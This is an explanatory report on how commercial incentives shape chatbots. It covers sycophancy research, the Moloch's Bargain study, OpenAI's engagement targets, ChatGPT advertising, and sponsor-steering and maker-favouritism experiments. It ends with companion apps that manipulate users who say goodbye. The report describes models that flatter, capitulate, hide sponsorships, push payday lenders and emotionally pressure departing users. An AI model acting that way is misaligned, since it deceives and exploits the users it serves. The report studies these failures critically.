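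Meta's researchers noticed the repeated goodbyes because they were conspicuous, and treated them as a limit on how strongly to train models on the signal. Less visible problems are more worrying. The heart-predicting model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down proper refusals because users seldom like being refused. Filtering out such data helped only slightly. Han and colleagues still suggest using predicted hearts to decide which models to release, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Under that rule, a more honest model could be rejected because it was predicted to get fewer hearts, unless the other checks carried enough weight.

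### Where sycophancy enters a model

Sycophancy has sources other than user feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured 13 publicly available models from five families at different stages of training, and found two behaviours with different origins. One is deference, in which the model's answer shifts towards a claim in the prompt. Every base model did this before being trained as an assistant, presumably because text on the internet usually agrees with what came before it. The other is capitulation, in which a model drops its answer when the user objects. Base models rarely capitulated, while every model with later training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these models abandoned answers they had held firmly as often as those they had held loosely.

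Later training includes imitating sample answers as well as learning from preferences, so this result does not show that approval ratings are the only cause. But the reward models that stand in for human judgement also tend to reward agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions they could answer correctly, after adding a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models switched to the user's answer 25% to 87% of the time on school mathematics, and 22% to 55% of the time on a broad test of academic knowledge. Training a chatbot against such a model teaches it to agree even if no user ever rates its answers.

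The same researchers tried to remove the part of each model's internal representation that tracks agreement with the user, with mixed results. This cut one model's switching rate on a set of difficult questions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but raised another's rate on mathematics from 75.6% to 88.7%.

### Competing for a simulated audience

Approval can also distort what AI systems write for other people, such as shoppers or voters. El and Zou (2025) named this pattern *Moloch's Bargain*, after a god associated with human sacrifice who has come to symbolize competition that makes everyone give up something they value. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for American political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.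 Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 invented people. For each item, the model in training wrote two messages, and each audience member explained their thoughts and chose one. In the first training method, the model learned to imitate the message the majority chose. The second, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what each audience member had thought. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content, with one question for each kind of harm.

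The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Nobody sold anything. The first figure is a win rate, meaning that the audience chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained one's 56.3% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The two figures also come from different training methods. Llama won 56.3% of the time with the first method, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and 55.9% with text feedback, which raised it by 14.0%. The summary's figures for elections mix results from the two models in the same way. The results for text feedback alone look like this:

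| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harm counted | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
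| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Most of the absolute changes are small. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in a thousand. The largest change is in Qwen's posts, where disinformation rose by about 31 in a thousand. Llama's posts improved on the same task while winning more often, so training for approval does not always make a model less truthful, at least by this measure.

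The measure is crude. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source, whether or not it was true. One flagged post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 where the article reported at least 78. A message counted as populist if it used charged phrases such as "take back", which some readers would not consider a harm. El and Zou checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand for each question and mostly agreed, but found that it had missed several cases of encouragement to unsafe behaviour.

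The simulated audience of 20 personas included film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and since one model played them all, they probably had more similar tastes than 20 real people would. They also saw only the messages, so inventing details carried no penalty. Real customers can look up a product or send it back, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might reduce the harm. When they repeated the experiment with personas defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the gains in win rate persisted, as did the average increases in misrepresentation and populism. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

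El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after it was trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the simulation predicts which pitches people find appealing, though the choices came from only 38 people, so they aren't independent. It does not show that deception won people over. By GPT-4o's count, only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches misrepresented the product. Even if those pitches had won every comparison, they would explain at most 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points that Llama gained. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. A seller could probably discard the dishonest pitches and keep most of the gain, so the shadow price of honesty, in the terms of the worked example, was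 low.

Companies have started to impose some limits of this kind. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### A month of daily conversation

Whether the chatbots people like and use often are also good for them depends partly on how those chatbots affect their lives outside the chat. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied these effects in the autumn of 2024 and published the results a month before the HH episode. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice)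 with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and more compulsive in their use, and they socialised less. The link was strongest for dependence. These comparisons adjust for each person's starting scores, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Someone who had a bad month may have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result. An experiment that assigned people different daily limits would give better evidence of whether heavier use causes these outcomes.

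Random assignment does support some causal conclusions. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text, so design can raise engagement by about 40%. Yet at the same amount of use, people in the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group, so more engaging design did not simply mean worse outcomes. This advantage faded with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. The comparisons of loneliness, dependence and socialising adjust for time spent, which the voice itself had changed, so they do not capture the full effect of giving someone a more engaging voice.

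Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the groups. Every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether ChatGPT or the season caused either change. A month is also a short time, and five minutes a day is light use. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, whereas some people in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined this experiment with a survey of more than 4,000 users and an automated analysis of over 3 million conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. A/B tests can miss harm to a small group like this, because the average still goes up when a new version pleases most people a little and badly harms one user in a thousand.

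When OpenAI released HH, it already had evidence about dependence from its own researchers. It later admitted that its work on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process.

### "Healthy engagement" and a target of 5%

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wants to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it tracks whether they return because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable, since people do abandon useless products, but a return visit alone doesn't show whether the user came back for help with a spreadsheet or could not stay away.

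GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI began searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory behind the earlier study found that GPT-5 also handled simulated crises better but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

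After this release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures indicate roughly how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but they don't measure how many it made worse.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily active users 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Customers could choose a friendlier personality, and adults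 would later have access to erotic conversations.

In early December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In a memo, he called for improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that approach and could now benefit from it.

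Engineers had another reason to return to these signals. An employee told Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati, in *How OpenAI’s Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, that every major model upgrade used to bring a surge in use, but some staff had noticed a worrying change in how people reacted to improvements. If greater intelligence adds less and less to daily use, the shadow price of a limit on flattery rises, as it did in the worked example.

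OpenAI has not simply given in to this pressure. It retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 despite protests from people attached to it. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people still used the model every day, and that they blamed the colder manner of its successor, GPT-5.2, partly on safeguards that discouraged such attachments. They made up about 0.1% of OpenAI's users, so losing them would be a small commercial sacrifice. DT Next's *High-wire act* describes how the company has also put more resources into Codex, its coding product for businesses, and income from businesses depends less on whether a chatbot feels like a friend.

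Sycophancy has proved harder to remove than some other faults. A Stanford study tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years and found that nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. The newest models almost never invent references, but three weaknesses have grown, including the tendency to agree with users, according to Gubailovsky's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"). Commercial incentives may explain the difference. An invented reference annoys the user who discovers it, so companies and users both want it gone, whereas many users enjoy agreement.

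### Which problem was it?

The release of HH was mainly a measurement failure. OpenAI's figures indicated that users would welcome the update, but the most vocal users hated it. When the company learned more, it reversed course within days at its own expense, as a company would if it had relied on a poor measure of its own goal. Sycophancy tests and a stronger role for expert testers are suitable remedies.

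The decision to restore GG is harder to classify. OpenAI already knew this version was too agreeable but kept it because it was better at mathematics and coding, which users also wanted. Most users may have been better off as a result. But the people who benefited from better code were not necessarily the people harmed by flattery. A company that judges its models by user numbers has little reason to notice the difference, although lawsuits over users' deaths have since given OpenAI a reason to.

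The clearest sign of a conflict of interest is the Code Orange memo. OpenAI knew far more about the dangers of an over-validating chatbot in October than in April, yet its head of product described the safer version as a commercial problem. Better information did not remove the pressure, because the company also learned how much its caution hurt the business. The evidence does not prove that OpenAI traded users' welfare for growth. The reports do not describe how the company meant to gain the 5%, and a chatbot can be warm without being dishonest. Some of the people who complained about GPT-5 may also have been right about what was good for them.

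That last possibility complicates any remedy, since somebody has to decide which of a user's wishes count. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that people want accurate and honest AI when they think about it, but reward agreement in the moment. They would make accuracy and honesty firm constraints, and judge advice by its results instead of by ratings. They also warn that a system trained on results alone might learn to deceive people for their own good.

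After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This would catch flattery that users eventually tire of, but not flattery that keeps them satisfied while they make worse decisions. To find the latter, OpenAI would have to follow users in its A/B tests for months, ask how their lives were going, and check whether the versions that kept the most users also left them better off.

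## Advertising and self-interest in a chatbot's answers

Advertising gives a company a financial interest in what its chatbot recommends, as well as in how often people use it. A company funded by subscriptions earns the same whichever kettle a user buys. If kettle makers pay it for customers, it earns more when users buy from the makers that pay the most.

The simplest kind of chatbot ad appears in a box beside the answer, and the model has no part in it. An ad can also appear inside the answer, such as a sponsored hotel among the suggestions for a weekend in Lisbon. Or the company running the chatbot can name its commercial partners in the system prompt and let the model decide how to treat them. Companies can also use conversations to target ads elsewhere, as Meta does when it draws on people's exchanges with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps (Ji, Xu and Feng, *Monetizing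 Intelligence*, 2026).

Ads inside answers are hard to detect with ordinary performance tests. When researchers instructed models to work ads into their replies, scores fell by only about 2% on certain benchmarks, according to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024).

People care where a chatbot places an ad. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 258 conversations by placing the same ad before, early in, late in or after the same answer. It collected 18,576 human judgements, half on ads marked as sponsored and half on unmarked ones. People tended to like an ad least in the positions where it was easiest to notice. Marking the ad moved the preferred position towards the end of the answer, which suggests that people tolerate an ad in the middle more readily when it is unmarked. A company that dropped the label and then placed ads by user preference would tend to put them where they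 are hardest to tell from advice.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

In 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, contrasts that remark with OpenAI's announcement on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads on American users of ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month plans. The test began in February and included only logged-in adults.

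The process has four steps, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) and OpenAI's help page for advertisers describe between them:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks up ads that match.
2. A language model trained for this job reads the conversation and nominates candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that it interprets what the user wants over several messages.
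3. The eligible ads enter an auction that takes account of both bids and relevance.
4. The winning ad appears with a label, apart from the answer.

OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In such an auction, the system usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose a user asks about growing tomatoes. A tool shop bids $4 per click with a relevance of 0.5, which gives a score of 2.0, and a seed company bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, which gives 2.7. The seed company wins and pays about $2.22 per click, because $2.22 × 0.9 is about 2.0, the tool shop's score. The weighting helps protect users from ads unrelated to their question. It also suits OpenAI, because users rarely click on such ads.

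The information OpenAI uses to choose ads varies. At launch, the company said it used the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads (quoted in Battelle, 2026, *First Look at OpenAI Ads*). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, describes matching ads to the current conversation, with wider context added "depending on the country and a user's settings". Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026), published the same day, describes ads chosen from the current conversation and not from past chats or memories, which presumably applies where the wider matching is off.

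OpenAI pledges that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never see private conversations. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive topics, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*. Users can avoid ads by moving to a more expensive plan or by accepting fewer daily messages on the free one.

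OpenAI's ad system runs separately from the system that writes replies. This separation makes it difficult for an advertiser to buy a sentence in an answer, but it doesn't determine how OpenAI trains the model. If OpenAI ever rewarded the model for conversations that bring in more advertising revenue, its answers could gradually focus more on shopping even if the two systems stayed separate.

Outsiders can study some aspects of advertising in chatbots. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) describes a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Knowing who sees an ad does not show whether it affected the answer above it. An auditor could test that by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads, but this would not detect training that changed the answers for everyone. Detecting that would require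 comparing successive versions of the model.

### The pressure to sell more

ChatGPT's ad business grew from an annual pace of $100 million in March to $1 billion by 31 August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach*. The Daily Upside reports that in April OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. Even if ads had earned at the August pace since launch, they would have brought in only about $550 million by the end of August. OpenAI would then need roughly $490 million a month for the rest of the year to reach its target, almost six times the August pace.

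The ads may also be overpriced. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, estimates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would be worth about $0.26 to an advertiser who wanted the same return as on Google. One advertiser paid $1.72 a click. A single advertiser is thin evidence, but if that price is typical, OpenAI will have to charge less or make its ads sell more.

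OpenAI is working on new ad formats. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, described in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, which let a user who clicks on an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI also plans to let businesses reach users in "more native ways". In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported deals with two advertising-software companies whose tools let advertisers bid for unfilled space. Battelle compares this to Google's early ads and Facebook's in 2012, which also started out modest. OpenAI has promised always to offer an ad-free plan, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that the company has not ruled out ads on other paid plans.

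A company that keeps ads out of its chatbot's answers could forgo a lot of revenue. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when the chatbot tried to persuade them as when they used the search engine. They may be more careful when spending a lot of money, but even a much smaller effect would matter to a company that charges advertisers by the click or the sale, as OpenAI already does for most of its campaigns.

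OpenAI reports that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience have stayed strong during the expansion, but its announcement gives no figures. These measures would also probably miss steering that users did not notice.

### What models do when an operator has sponsors

In the best-known experiments on chatbot advertising, researchers put information about sponsors in the model's system prompt. OpenAI says sponsorship does not affect ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, the results do not describe ChatGPT, but they do indicate what a travel site, shop or other business could get the same models to do with a short instruction.

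Wu, Liu and colleagues tested 23 models in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (April 2026, revised in August). In the April version's first experiment, the model works as a booking assistant for a site with sponsoring airlines. It has two flights to offer the user, a sponsored one and a comparable one at roughly half the price. The user's job and circumstances suggest either wealth or hardship. They ran each model with each kind of user 100 times with step-by-step reasoning and 100 times without, where the model allowed both.

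Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive sponsored flight 83% of the time. Models generally recommended it less often to users who seemed poor, but eight of the 23 still did so more than half the time. Only Gemini 3 Pro, at 0%, and Claude 4.5 Opus, at 27%, stayed below 30% for these users. Reasoning raised the rate for users who seemed wealthy by about 17.5 percentage points. It lowered the rate for those who seemed poor by an average of 9 points, but that drop was within the margin of error.

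To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth, *w*, and the site's commission rate, *r*. They assumed that the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight equal

α + β × (c₁ − c₂) / w + γ × r × c₂

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight and c₂ is the price of the sponsored one. The first term, α, is a baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor. The second term lowers the odds of that recommendation when the extra cost is large relative to the user's wealth, and the third raises them when the site earns more from the sale. Most models had a substantial baseline tendency and responded to the user's wealth, but few responded consistently to the commission. They seem to have been following a cue more than calculating how to increase the site's earnings, although some recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly have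 raised the rate.

Models only partly accounted for the user's wealth. When users could afford only the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average, mostly because of weaker models. When users could afford neither, the average was 31.5%.

Telling models to act only in the customer's interest made most of them recommend sponsored options less often, though many did not stop entirely. The instruction had the opposite effect on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time when told to put the user first. A business that adds this instruction to its system prompt therefore has to check that it works.

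In the second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in 94% of cases when it reasoned first. The models did not lie about times or prices, but they failed to mention the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. A third set of tests covered other products. In one, a student asked for help with a mathematics problem that the model could solve itself, while the system prompt encouraged it to promote paid study services. In another, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost.

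| Model | Favoured the sponsored flight in its description | Left out the sponsorship | Advertised a study service | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 35–38% | 47% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18–51% | 81–99% | 0% | over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 65–74% | 39% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0–4% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

The two columns about flights count only the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Their ranges cover richer and poorer users, with and without reasoning where both were tested. No model did best on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender, but it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed sponsorship most often of the four, but it also praised the sponsor most.

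Some of this behaviour is ordinary commerce. Shop staff also mention the brands their employer prefers, and customers expect it because they know who pays the staff. A chatbot that doesn't disclose the sponsorship denies users that knowledge. Promoting the payday loans is harder to excuse, because the prompt told models to promote the lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. The models could have followed that instruction fully without mentioning a lender.

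Chatbots show little sign of selling unprompted. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, searched the first replies to 279 requests for recommendations or buying advice and found no phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". This is weak evidence, because Tannenbaum works for a company with a commercial interest in the subject and a model can steer a buyer without such phrases.

### A table against the sponsor

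In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in May on ten models that anyone can download and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with a range of 17% to 81%. The OpenAI models averaged 53.0%.

The researchers then tested replies a user could give. The most effective was a request, about thirty tokens long, for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. It cut the average to 1.0% for the downloadable models and to zero for the OpenAI models. With both prices side by side, the models hardly ever recommended the option that cost twice as much.

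This defence takes unusually little effort, but the user has to ask, and people who do not suspect a sponsor have no reason to. It also suits products that differ mainly in price, such as flights, whereas a person who urgently needs money and asks what to do is not making that kind of comparison. The downloadable models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 such conversations, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues conclude that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites can fix this, which leaves the models' safety training as the remaining option.

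The loan figures may be slightly too high. A program counted every reply that named one of the lenders or used a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, so it would also have counted a warning against payday loans. The researchers estimated the error rate at below 2% after reading 30 replies, but that sample is too small to support the estimate. Even if they found no mistakes, the true rate could be up to about 10%. An error of that size would not change the conclusion.

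Their first attempt at the replication shows why all such figures should be treated with caution. They used one language model to judge another's replies but gave the judge too little room to finish its reasoning. The program recorded the unfinished verdicts as unclear, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of around 65%. A company whose audit of its own chatbot had this fault would have concluded that there was no problem.

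### Playing down the maker's scandals

A chatbot can favour its maker even when no advertiser is paying. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 different prompts to ask 21 of those companies' models to discuss them. They scored how favourable each reply was to test whether models treated their own maker more favourably than other companies. They publicly registered their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards.

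Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their makers, a result very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001 for each company). They found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The largest effect was xAI's, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean a model always defends its maker and always condemns everyone else. Any usable model would score far below 1, so 0.15 is larger than it looks, but it still means that xAI's models favour the company somewhat, not that they always defend it.

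One of the most lopsided replies came from xAI's Grok 4.3. The prompt included a story that Grok had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, and the user asked how they should change their dealings with xAI. Grok replied that no change was needed and counted the company's quick response in its favour. The bias becomes visible when this reply is compared with Grok's less forgiving replies about other companies. A person in an ordinary conversation would never see those replies and might find this one reasonable.

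The study does not establish where the bias comes from. A company might train it in deliberately. xAI's head of engineering has acknowledged that a change to Grok's system prompt added an instruction to disregard sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A company might also cause the bias by accident, for example by training a model on many documents explaining the company's view of itself. Finke and Casper also consider that models may develop the bias without anyone choosing it. Anthropic's published constitution states that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users, so whatever the cause, Claude's result departs from Anthropic's stated policy.

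A chatbot's accidental bias toward its maker is still a problem for users, because the company has little commercial reason to look for it. By contrast, staff would probably notice within days if the model were unfairly harsh about the company. Separating ads from answers doesn't prevent this bias either, since no advertiser is involved.

### Who gains from ads and who loses

The main argument for advertising is that it pays for chatbot access for people who would otherwise have none. Ji and colleagues examine this with a mathematical model of a single company that sets the quality, number of ads and price of each chatbot plan it sells. People differ in how much they value quality, and the company cannot tell who values it most.

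Without ads, such a company leaves out some people who would pay more than it costs to serve them, because a decent cheap plan would tempt customers away from the expensive one. Suppose people's valuations, θ, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A unit of quality for someone at θ is then worth 2θ − 1 to the company, after subtracting the revenue it loses from customers with higher valuations. This is negative for people with θ below 1/2, so the company offers them nothing useful.

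Ads can make more people worth serving. If each unit of quality raises the value of the ads beside the service by 0.3, the company gains 2θ − 0.7 from each unit, ignoring the harm that ads do to the service. It is then worth serving everyone with θ above 0.35, instead of only those above 0.5.

Other users lose in this model. People in the middle get a plan with some ads. Because the ads partly spoil the plan's quality, these users will pay less for that quality, and the company supplies less of it. This makes the middle plan a poorer alternative for customers at the top, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

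Ji and colleagues then consider a cap on advertising, on a scale from 0 for no ads to 1 for the heaviest load. In one of their settings, total consumer surplus, which is the value people receive minus what they pay, comes out like this:

| Rule | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| No ads allowed | 0.0417 |
| Ads capped at 0.78 | 0.0490 |
| No limit | 0.0316 |

Users' average surplus is about 18% higher under the cap than under the ban, and about 55% higher than under unlimited advertising. To check the figure for the ban, suppose valuations θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and quality *q* costs *q*²/2 to supply. The company then gives each person in the upper half a quality of 2θ − 1, which leaves them a surplus of (θ − ½)². The average over everyone is 1/24, or 0.0417.

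A simpler example with invented numbers illustrates why a moderate cap on ads can be better for users than either a ban or no cap. Suppose ads at level *a* pay for a service of quality 10*a* but spoil a fraction 0.6*a* of it. A user who depends on ads to fund the service then receives 10*a*(1 − 0.6*a*). This is zero under a ban (*a* = 0), 4.0 at full load (*a* = 1), and highest, at 4.17, when *a* is about 0.83. Beyond that level, additional ads spoil more of the service than they pay for.

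These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that better answers make ads more valuable, which was not measured. Another is that people know how much the ads degrade each plan when they choose one. If a sponsor secretly influenced answers, people would overrate the plans with ads, and the surplus figures would no longer hold. The 0.78 figure is also a position on an abstract scale, so regulators could not use it directly as a limit on ads per conversation.

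The assumption of a single seller is also doubtful. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that people who pay for AI services are sensitive to price and switch readily. Only 20% to 45% of customers stay with a given major provider for a year. A company that raised the price of its ad-free plan because its cheaper plans had got worse might lose subscribers to a rival. People on free plans can leave too, but competition might not protect them in the same way because they have no subscription to cancel.

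### Ad-free subscription as an alternative

Anthropic took the opposite position to OpenAI in February 2026, when it said that Claude would stay free of ads, ruling out both sponsored links beside conversations and paid influence on answers. It argued that even ads kept separate from answers would give it a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude. This policy is attractive partly because users can check the visible part of it, since any ad in Claude would show that Anthropic had broken its word. ChatGPT users have to trust that the ads and answers they see are independent of each other.

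Few people pay for AI, however. Egan and colleagues found that about 2.9% of American consumers were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026, and that younger people and those with higher incomes were the most likely to pay. If subscriptions had to cover all costs, the other 97% would depend on whatever free service the companies chose to subsidise. OpenAI makes this point in defence of its ads, which help to fund a free plan for most of its more than 1 billion weekly users.

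The policy also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from large business customers. Since Anthropic gives up so little, its policy is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a billion free users to support.

Subscriptions leave other conflicts in place. A company that needs renewals still benefits from engagement. Three of the four companies whose models Finke and Casper found too favorable to their makers were also selling AI access long before ChatGPT carried ads. Another option is to ban ads for particular groups, as one US bill would do for minors. OpenAI already lets free users turn off ads in return for fewer messages. This gives people who cannot pay for a subscription a way to avoid ads, if the smaller allowance is large enough to be useful.

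## Companion chatbots, sexual content and children

Apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Companies that sell subscriptions profit from keeping people attached to their product, and customers of companion apps are paying for that attachment. A shopping assistant still works if the company stops it from favouring sponsors, but removing a companion's warmth would make it useless to the people who wanted one.

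### Warmth, memory and constant availability

A companion chatbot is kind, remembers what people tell it and answers at any hour. These qualities give lonely people reasons to come back, but also make it easier to do without other people, who get tired, forget things and want something in return. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it warned in its documentation that memory creates "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence" (quoted by Elgan, 2026, in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some outside testers of ChatGPT's more humanlike voice told it "I'll miss you" when they finished.

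The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Earlier research by the marketing scholar Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT linked heavier use of ChatGPT to more loneliness, though the heavier use may not have caused it. Both findings could be right, since a conversation with a chatbot can comfort someone in the moment and still replace a call to a friend.

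### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which lets the app detect when it is about to lose their attention. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. More than half of the longest conversations included a farewell.

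The researchers tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They judged 59% of replies manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and none for Flourish. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading and describing the companion grabbing the user's arm.

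The paper found manipulation in 31% of the apps' replies to farewells, or 37% when the app Flourish is excluded. Its abstract reports the 37% figure and describes the sample as "1,200 real farewells", but a language model wrote the farewells and only the apps' replies were real.

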